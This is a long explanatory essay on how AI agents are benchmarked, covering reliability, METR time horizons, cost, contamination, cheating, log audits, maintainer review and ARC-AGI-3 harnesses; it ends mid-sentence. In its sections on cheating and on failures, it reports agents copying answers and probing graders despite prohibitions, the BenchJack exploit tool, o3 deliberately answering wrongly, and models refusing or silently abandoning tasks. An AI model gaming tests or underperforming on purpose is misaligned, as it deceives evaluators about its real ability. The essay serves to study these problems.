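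The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Leaving out those 24 tasks raised accuracy considerably. It also made the agents look better at judging their own work, because an agent that solves a task but is marked wrong due to a faulty answer key appears overconfident.

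Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents tended to take similar actions from run to run but in different orders, and even the newest models often failed tasks they had completed before. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways.

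Surprisingly, many models also lost accuracy when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, even though most of the same models coped well with broken tools. Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Recent models' stated confidence also matched their success rates more closely, but on GAIA, some of the newest models had become worse at telling their successes from their failures.

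The study used only two benchmarks, each with one harness, which is a narrow basis for judging agents in general, and the GPT-6 models came out too late to be included. The individual results are more useful than the overall average, because averaging measures as different as the order of actions and the accuracy of confidence ratings requires arbitrary weights, as the researchers acknowledge. They leave safety out of the average so that good behaviour on most tasks can't offset a rare disaster.

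### How errors build up

Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of getting through 69 steps, and only about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100. To have a 90% chance over 100 steps, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can complete with the same chance of success, so an improvement that looks tiny on a one-step test can matter a lot on a long task.

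This calculation assumes that no error can be repaired and that each step's outcome is independent of the others. Neither holds very well.

The best evidence that agents can recover from faults comes from an experiment in which Rabanser and colleagues made tools time out, refuse a login or return an error, with a probability of 20%. If every tool call carried that risk and no fault could be repaired, an agent that needed ten calls would finish about 11% of its tasks. Most models scored nearly as well as they did without the faults, so they must have retried or found another way. But these faults were easy to notice, because a tool that times out usually produces an error message, while an agent that enters two paid bags instead of one gets no message. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often agents catch their own mistakes.

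METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI agents can do, has data on whether failures are independent. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were random slips, with an even chance of at least one slip per run, six runs at a task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. Much of the failure therefore comes from particular tasks that the agent can't do, even with repeated attempts. The 99% calculation is useful as a general warning about long tasks, but it is less useful for predicting how an agent will do on a particular one.

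### METR's time horizon

The number of steps is an awkward measure of a task's length, because one agent may write a program in a single step and another in twenty. METR measures length by how long the task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed this method. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which an agent using the model succeeds on 50% of attempts.

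METR's Time Horizon 1.1, the version it introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.) For 29% of the tasks it had no valid timings, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and used an expert's estimate instead. The agent then attempts each task several times, typically six or eight, and METR fits a curve to the results:

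chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. METR finds the values of *h* and β that make the agent's actual results most likely, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is *h* ÷ 4^(1/β).

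Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises a risk report in which METR put the best public models of early 2026 at a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.67, which would give an agent an 84% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 39% chance of completing a 24-hour one.

If agents failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, as the 99% calculation would suggest, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. In Metavert's figures, it is between a quarter and a tenth. Agents fail surprisingly often on short tasks, given how well they do on long ones. Mistakes in the human timings could explain part of this, because they tend to lower the 80% horizon and, for the strongest models, raise the 50% horizon.

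#### The latest values

GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5 about 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, and every 131 days since 2023.

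By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Cotra, who works there, warned that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later labelled any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to what the model could do.

METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

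Models did worse on the judgment tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The work-week figure therefore applies to tasks whose results a grader can check.

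#### Objections and METR's replies

Some criticism is about how people read the chart. Replying to critics in January, a METR researcher who co-wrote the original paper explained that a 12-hour horizon means an agent can replace 12 hours of human labour with a 50% success rate (METR, 2026). It doesn't mean the agent can work alone for 12 hours, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. The human in the comparison is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project well, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of an experienced employee's work.

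The choice of tasks is harder to defend. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic, and METR largely accepts this. The tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can score, and agents did worse in METR's studies when tasks were messier or when graders judged the work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from METR's chart with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the inferred horizon for September was 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which would put those figures at about 12 and 9 minutes.

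However, METR never measured the 26.7 hours, which is an extrapolation from another index of AI ability. In the risk report that Metavert summarises, METR judged that the companies' internal models had 80% horizons of three to four hours in early 2026. The extrapolation may explain some of Naam's gap, but three hours is still much longer than 12 minutes.

Other critics question the precision of the time horizons, and METR has done much of this work itself. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) described a mistake in its fitting method that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to a quarter. The note also reports that Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9 if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, because the fitted curve would have been steeper. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes,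 mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public research tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of them. Most of the alternative modelling choices gave estimates within METR's confidence intervals, but these are very wide.

Equal multiples of task length may also not mean equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

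The growth rate seems more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all tasks alike multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't change the growth rate.

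A past growth rate is not enough to make a forecast. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis, found that exponential and faster-than-exponential growth fit the data equally well but give quite different dates for reaching very long horizons. METR says it drew an exponential because that fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

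According to the same reanalysis, METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR doesn't model how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Most of METR's alternative curves would instead lengthen the 80% horizon, by as much as double. In the March note, METR mentions models that let difficulty differ from human time and expects their results to stay within the confidence intervals, but it had not yet explored them thoroughly. Until someone settles this, the 80% figures deserve less trust than the trend. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

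### Why accuracy needs a cost beside it

Anyone who can check an agent's answers can raise its score by paying for more attempts. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, cite the programming system AlphaCode. It went from solving almost none of its problems at the first try to over 15% with a thousand tries and over 30% with a million. (A problem counted as solved if one of ten selected answers was right.)

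The paper's main experiment used HumanEval's 164 programming exercises. Kapoor and colleagues re-ran three published agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, which test their own code and then debug it, reflect on it or explore other solutions. They compared these with three very simple agents:

- "Retry" asked the same model again, up to five times, if its code failed the example tests.
- "Warming" did the same but made the model's output a little more random each time.
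- "Escalation" began with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure.

None of the elaborate agents was significantly more accurate than warming. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. Escalation was more accurate than a version of LDB that used GPT-3.5, at less than half the cost. A leaderboard that showed only accuracy would have hidden these differences in cost, and might have led researchers to credit planning and reflection for gains that came from retrying.

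Kapoor and colleagues recommend plotting agents' accuracy against their cost to find those that no other agent beats on both. Designers can also optimize accuracy and cost together. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, Kapoor's team searched for shorter prompts that kept accuracy about the same. This reduced the running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B. The savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 tasks.

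HumanEval's exercises are short and came with example tests, which makes them ideal for retries. Elaborate methods may do more on harder work, and the paper notes that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, beat GPT-4o with retries even after allowing for the extra computing. The case for reporting cost holds either way, because without it nobody can tell which kind of gain they are looking at. Buyers need the cost in dollars, but researchers who compare models over several years may prefer a measure of computing, because prices fall and large companies can charge less.

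More spending doesn't always improve results, as Claude Fable 5.2's scores on FrontierCode 2.0 at "Max" effort show. Newer models can also be better and quicker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These times are simulated, and a quicker model isn't necessarily cheaper.

Dividing the cost of a run by the success rate gives the cost of each completed task, which makes it fairer to compare a cheap agent that often fails with an expensive one that seldom does. In the 2024 τ-bench tests, GPT-4o cost 38 cents per shop task and completed about 61% of the tasks, so each completed task cost about 62 cents. This figure includes the money spent on failed runs but not any other harm they cause. It is about right for a failed code fix that a programmer can discard, but much too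 low for a refund paid to the wrong customer.

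## Does a high score show that the agent can do the work?

Knowing the cost of a completed task is useful only if the agent completed it. An agent can pass without doing the work, because the model remembers the answer or the agent finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't have been available. It can also fail because a website blocked it or a tool was missing. Sometimes an agent does the work and passes the tests, but the people who would have to use the result don't want it.

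### Answers the model has seen before

Contamination, where a model has seen test material during training, helps an agent less directly than it helps a model taking a multiple-choice exam. The model can repeat a memorised answer, but the agent still has to find the faulty file, edit it and leave the software working. Contamination still helps agents, because many AI companies train their models on the public software projects that supply SWE-bench's tasks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the human repair, or exact details of the fault report, for some tasks.

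OpenAI also found signs that models succeed more often on problems they have seen, partly because they know details that an overly strict test requires but the bug report leaves out. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* traces such mismatches between test and report to the long discussions programmers often have while working on a change.

A model that can recite a repair might have solved the task anyway, so we can't tell from these findings how many points contamination adds. Contamination probably matters most near the top of the leaderboard. When the best models pass about 95% of SWE-bench Verified, many of the tasks that still separate them may be nearly impossible to pass without remembering the repair.

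### Answers within the agent's reach

A model that hasn't memorized the answer may still find it in the test environment. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench, where the agent should get a software project as it stood before the repair. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* explains that IQuest-Coder's environment held the project's complete history, including later changes, so the agent could look up the repairs. A developer known as Xeophon pointed this out, but the model had already attracted attention for days.

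*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that IQuest-Coder had a claimed score of 81.4% and copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers. Excluding those answers lowers the score to about 61%, although the model might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

Agents with web access can find answers online even when the test environment doesn't contain them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected several cases in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. Some agents researching questions online came across the benchmark's dataset, remarked that they had found "a benchmark for testing AI systems", and copied the answers. In cybersecurity exercises that require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden string, some agents found the string in blog posts.

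Estimates of how often agents cheat vary widely. Two earlier audits of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, reports a far higher rate. It gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 logs. Under the ordinary instructions, agents passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Agents searched for published solutions or read the answers from the test system's files. All but one of the models cheated, and some had pass rates up to five times what they would have been without cheating.

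"Cheating" may be too harsh a word for some of this, because a human security tester would also search the web unless told not to. The other two sets of instructions did forbid it. The strictest set listed the prohibited actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Those instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning than before. Agents also shifted from searching the web to probing the test system.

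In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested models on unseen programming problems in an environment that contained no answers. Nearly every model searched for answers anyway, in less and less obvious places, and mostly on the hardest problems. Gui believes that models pick up this habit in training, when they practise on real software projects, are rewarded each time the tests pass, and can sometimes reach the answers. The results fit that explanation, but an agent might also search because it is stuck. Either way, leaked answers are likely to raise scores most on the hard tasks, the ones that distinguish the best agents.

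#### Near-perfect scores with nothing solved

Wang, Li and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built BenchJack to find out how high an agent could score without doing the work. It directs a coding agent to look for weaknesses in a benchmark and exploit them. They applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks covering software repair, web browsing, and desktop and command-line work. BenchJack found a way to cheat on all ten, and got a near-perfect score on nine without solving a single task.

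BenchJack also found 219 separate flaws, which the researchers sorted into eight classes. For example, some benchmarks did not separate the agent from the grader, and others supplied the answers with the test. BenchJack had to start each benchmark in the official way and could use only the information and actions available to a model during a test, so a real agent could have exploited the same flaws.

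On these benchmarks, then, a high score can't prove ability unless someone also checks how the agent got it. Published scores aren't necessarily fake, though. The inflation in actual runs, such as IQuest-Coder's and those Kouremetis audited, was serious but much less than BenchJack achieved.

Some of the flaws are fairly easy to repair. Wang and colleagues alternated between attacking and repairing four benchmarks whose basic design was sound. This reduced the share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit from nearly 100% to under 10%. Within three rounds, BenchJack could no longer exploit WebArena or OSWorld, though a better attacker might still succeed.

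### Failures that are not the agent's fault

Scores can also be too low. On web benchmarks, pop-ups and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep programs out) can stop an agent that would otherwise have finished. A company that wants an agent to book hotels on real websites should count these failures, because the agent will meet the same obstacles there, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model can plan a trip should leave them out.

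Other failures come from the way testers set up the benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues report that in some evaluations, errors in using tools account for more than half of all failures. On one cybersecurity test, researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing missing software packages. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers and understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%.

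Sometimes a task never runs. According to The Decoder, OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. If a company counted the other 23 as failures, a perfect agent would score only 95.4%.

Limits on time and tokens also hold scores down. An analysis that Kirgis and colleagues cite found that agents' results on cybersecurity tasks kept improving up to 50 million tokens per run, with each tenfold increase in tokens adding about the same amount. A test with a lower limit may therefore miss much of what an attacker could do with more tokens. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and models' scores rose significantly, so at least some of their earlier failures must have come from the set-up.

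A model can also fail because it won't try. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, found that it had underestimated models on a cybersecurity test because some refused the task or quietly stopped working on it. In tests by the safety organisation Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 sometimes gave wrong answers to science questions on purpose, after reasoning that a good result would count against it. Such a failure on a test of dangerous abilities doesn't prove that the model is harmless.

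### Reading the logs

A table of scores doesn't show which passes and failures an agent deserved, so Kirgis and colleagues want researchers to read agents' logs as a routine part of testing. A pass or fail can't confirm what people who rely on a benchmark usually assume: that a high score reflects real ability, that this ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent will use it safely. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs from well-known benchmarks and compared the problems they found with those reported by METR, Apollo Research and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes.

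As an example, they examined the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, using runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones, since both patterns suggest a faulty task. They then had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review the logs of failed runs, along with the airline's rules and the answer key, to judge whether the agent had really made a mistake. Finally, the researchers checked each task themselves.

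Researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's rules, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a ticket without a valid reason. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had errors in the database, tools or grading. In one of these, the date of birth in the answer key didn't match the one the agent's tools returned.

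When the team left out the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that agents passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks in all five runs, so even a flawless agent might have scored little more than 50% on the full set.

The audit was better at finding undeserved failures than undeserved passes, because the two models had instructions to skip any run that passed. The corrected 40.0% could therefore still include undeserved passes, such as those an agent can get by doing nothing.

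In the logs, agents with similar scores also behaved differently in ways that would matter to an airline choosing between them. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

#### Objections, costs and blind spots

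Wang and colleagues lean toward building better tests instead of relying on logs, because log readers can find cheating only after it has happened, reading every run is expensive, and automated detectors are unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut, especially as agents become more capable and tasks get longer. The two approaches work well together, because when log readers find a new shortcut, the benchmark's makers learn what to repair.

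A success reached through a shortcut doesn't show the ability the benchmark is supposed to predict, though it may show another kind of ability, and some argue that it should count for that reason. An agent that copies a repair from a project's future history will have nothing to copy when a customer reports a new fault.

A more practical objection is that reading logs is expensive. A single log can run to a million tokens, and researchers may need a model to read it several times while they refine the model's instructions. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this still costs less than running the agent again, because an agent processes its growing record at every step and a log reader doesn't. They give no prices, and people still have to check the results.

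The researchers have good reason to insist on those checks. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 tasks on their own list of faulty ones, but it also flagged 12 sound tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the 25, along with nine sound tasks. If the team had relied on either model alone, it would have discarded about two-thirds of the benchmark.

People disagree too, though less often. Kirgis and colleagues found the earlier list by Cuadron and colleagues only after finishing their own, and the two lists agree on 41 of the 50 tasks.

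A log may be missing part of the run because the harness failed to record it, and Wang and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written reasoning isn't always a faithful account of what it is doing. Companies may also refuse to publish logs to protect trade secrets or users' privacy, or to keep the tasks out of future training data. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that companies remove sensitive details and give independent evaluators controlled access.

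### Would a maintainer accept the change?

The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide what goes into its official code, may reject a repair even if it is the agent's own work and passes fair tests. They also care whether a change is readable and follows the project's conventions.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes an experiment in which four maintainers from three of SWE-bench's projects reviewed 296 repairs by agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging means accepting it.) The repairs covered 95 tasks and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without knowing whether a person or a model had written each repair, the maintainers either accepted it or asked for changes and gave a reason.

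Since such decisions are partly subjective, METR also had the maintainers review 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68%. METR treated that figure as the standard for human work and divided each agent's acceptance rate by it, so an agent with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

On average, the adjusted rate was 24 percentage points lower than the agents' SWE-bench score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. Some of the rejected repairs were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the fault, and the tests had missed these errors.

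The acceptance rate hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but the reasons for rejection showed progress. Many repairs that would once have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for quality. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than SWE-bench scores. METR considers the evidence for this gap weak because it was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

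The comparison isn't entirely fair to the agents. They had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the code. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, and doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human repairs, which would make the agents look worse. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

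The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may be smaller for the models of late 2026. But a high SWE-bench score can't show that the gap has closed, because the benchmark's tests don't check for most of what the maintainers objected to.

### How FrontierCode grades mergeable code

The FrontierCode benchmark is designed to incorporate the judgment of project maintainers. Its maker, Cognition, sells a coding agent called Devin and so has an interest in the results. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the original method, most of which version 2.0 keeps. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The agent gets a short description of the job, along with the project's rules on testing and style, and has to work out the rest from the code.

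The grader then checks the agent's work against a list of criteria. It runs tests to see whether the new code works and whether the old code still does. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on faulty code can't detect the fault. Other checks limit how much the agent may change and where. A language model reviews the code's quality. On open-ended tasks, a model can adapt the tests to the agent's solution so that good work doesn't fail because of an unexpected function name.

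The maintainer marks a criterion as a "blocker" if failing it would stop them from accepting the change. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Cognition runs each model five times at every effort setting, averages the scores, and reports the best setting.

In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. When a warning was several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text, so an ordinary test of the output would pass. But if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The task's author made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero. Another maintainer might have accepted it and asked for a correction later,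 and METR's 68% suggests that such differences are common.

To test the criteria, each author tries to get a deliberately bad solution past them, then checks that a good but unusual one passes. Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode passes wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro, but this figure comes from Cognition's own analysis. The company keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. To deal with answers on the web, version 1.1 gives a zero to runs flagged for unfair internet use, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

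Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version, released in October. Compared with version 1.1, it draws on 55% more projects, has 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means doing what the request implies but doesn't spell out. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

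The new version separates models much more clearly. Eight models that scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1 scored between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, and GPT-6 Astra came second at 42.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% is not the share of its changes that maintainers would accept. A solution that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share that clears them must be at least 49.1%. If those solutions earned 80% of the points on average, for instance, the share would be about 61%.

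FrontierCode's standard may also be higher than the one projects apply themselves. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, often because Cognition's reviewers found cases the original programmers had overlooked. An agent could therefore score zero for code that the project would have merged.

### Evidence from real work

Even code that a maintainer would merge may not make a team more productive. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models could complete 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. Those models are now old, but the result is a reason not to predict productivity from a benchmark score.

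Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. According to MIT Sloan's summary, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), downloads did not rise to match. If both percentages applied to the same developers, they would be doing more than twice as much coding per release as before.

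This study bears only indirectly on benchmarks, because it measured what happened when people used AI, while a benchmark measures what an agent achieves alone on a task somebody has already chosen and described. Before a release, a team also has to decide what to build, review the code and make the parts work together, so releases could lag behind coding activity even if every change the AI wrote were perfect. A direct test of a benchmark would compare several agents' scores with how much each agent increased the output of similar teams.

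## Does a score measure the model or the software around it?

An agent's score depends on both the model and its harness, the software around it, but leaderboards usually list the score under the model's name. The clearest example of how much a harness can change a score is the dispute that followed OpenAI's July 2026 complaint about the official harness for ARC-AGI-3. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the benchmark with one harness and 98.0% with another, on the same games and at the same effort setting.

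### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop set up in 2024, built ARC-AGI-3 to test how efficiently an agent learns something new. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The agent is not told the rules or the goal. On each turn, it gets the current grid, which stays the same until it acts, and chooses one action, such as pressing a key, undoing the last move or clicking on a square.

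The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and avoided resemblances to existing games, so that an agent's prior knowledge would help as little as possible. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Anyone can play 25 of the games. Another 55 are "semi-private", which means ARC Prize keeps them secret but has to send them to AI companies' servers when it tests their models. It reserves the remaining 55 for a competition.

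ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how 458 members of the public set the human standard. They played in person, without instructions, and had one attempt at each game. When ARC Prize calls the games 100% solvable by humans, it means that at least two people completed each one. Most people did not complete all of them. All ten people who played one of the public games finished it, but only two of the 14 who played another did.

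The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people took. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it and uses the median player's number of actions, *h*, as the baseline. If the agent completes the level in *a* actions, then:

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)², up to a maximum of 115%

If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 scores 100% and one that takes 20 scores 25%. Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions penalises agents that succeed by trying everything. To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline, so a completed level scores at least 4%.

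A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. The game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. According to ARC Prize's documentation, an agent that completes only the first four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays. The overall score is the average of all the game scores.

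An agent could therefore complete every level and still score 50% if it took about 41% more actions than the baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, because many people got stuck and half of those who completed a level were slower than the median.

Only actions in the game count towards the score, so an agent can reason for any length of time between moves. Its score therefore depends a lot on whether it can remember that reasoning later.

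### What the official harness threw away

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, ARC Prize said it would use no harness for official scores, meaning no harness designed for these games. Some program still had to show the model each grid and carry out its moves. This minimal harness gave every model the same short instructions and no tools. It passed the model's whole reply on to the next turn, so the model could leave itself notes.

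ARC Prize had tested the alternative by hiring researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then trying these harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with one of the harnesses and 0% without it. On another game, it scored 0% either way. ARC Prize concluded that such a harness adds its designers' understanding of particular games, which doesn't help with new ones. The 97.1% score also showed that the model could read the grids and enter moves, so low scores couldn't be blamed on an inability to do either. The best official score at the time was 0.5%.

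By July, the best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the harness caused much of the trouble. OpenAI's models reason privately before they reply, and the harness discarded this reasoning after every action. If Sol worked out on its thirtieth move that a certain block opens a gate, but didn't say so in its reply, it had to work this out again on the thirty-first. It could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them.

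The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square, the history could hold at most 42 grids. A single level can take a person 50 actions, so an agent could lose its first discoveries before the level was over.

OpenAI re-ran the public games with two of its standard settings switched on. One kept Sol's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, which OpenAI calls compaction, summarised old history instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol now completed all six levels. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, this way, so the official harness had tested Sol under unfamiliar conditions.

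OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score. Five days earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had set an official record of 30.2%, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this with Sol's 38.3%. But Opus 5's score came from the semi-private games and Sol's from the public ones. It isn't clear which set is harder, since the semi-private games are harder according to ARC Prize's paper, but the public ones are harder according to its current testing policy. With the official harness, Sol had done better on the public games than on the semi-private ones, so its 38.3% doesn't show that it had overtaken Opus 5.

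The comparison within the public games is much stronger evidence, because OpenAI changed only the treatment of reasoning and history. Chollet largely accepted this comparison. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but considered general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He admitted that companies with different settings might not compete on equal terms, but thought this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

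### The same model with both harnesses

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in both ways. Its Standard harness is the minimal one, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the AI company's own features for managing memory. For Astra, this meant keeping the private reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, and summarising long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons (costs here are rounded to the nearest $100):

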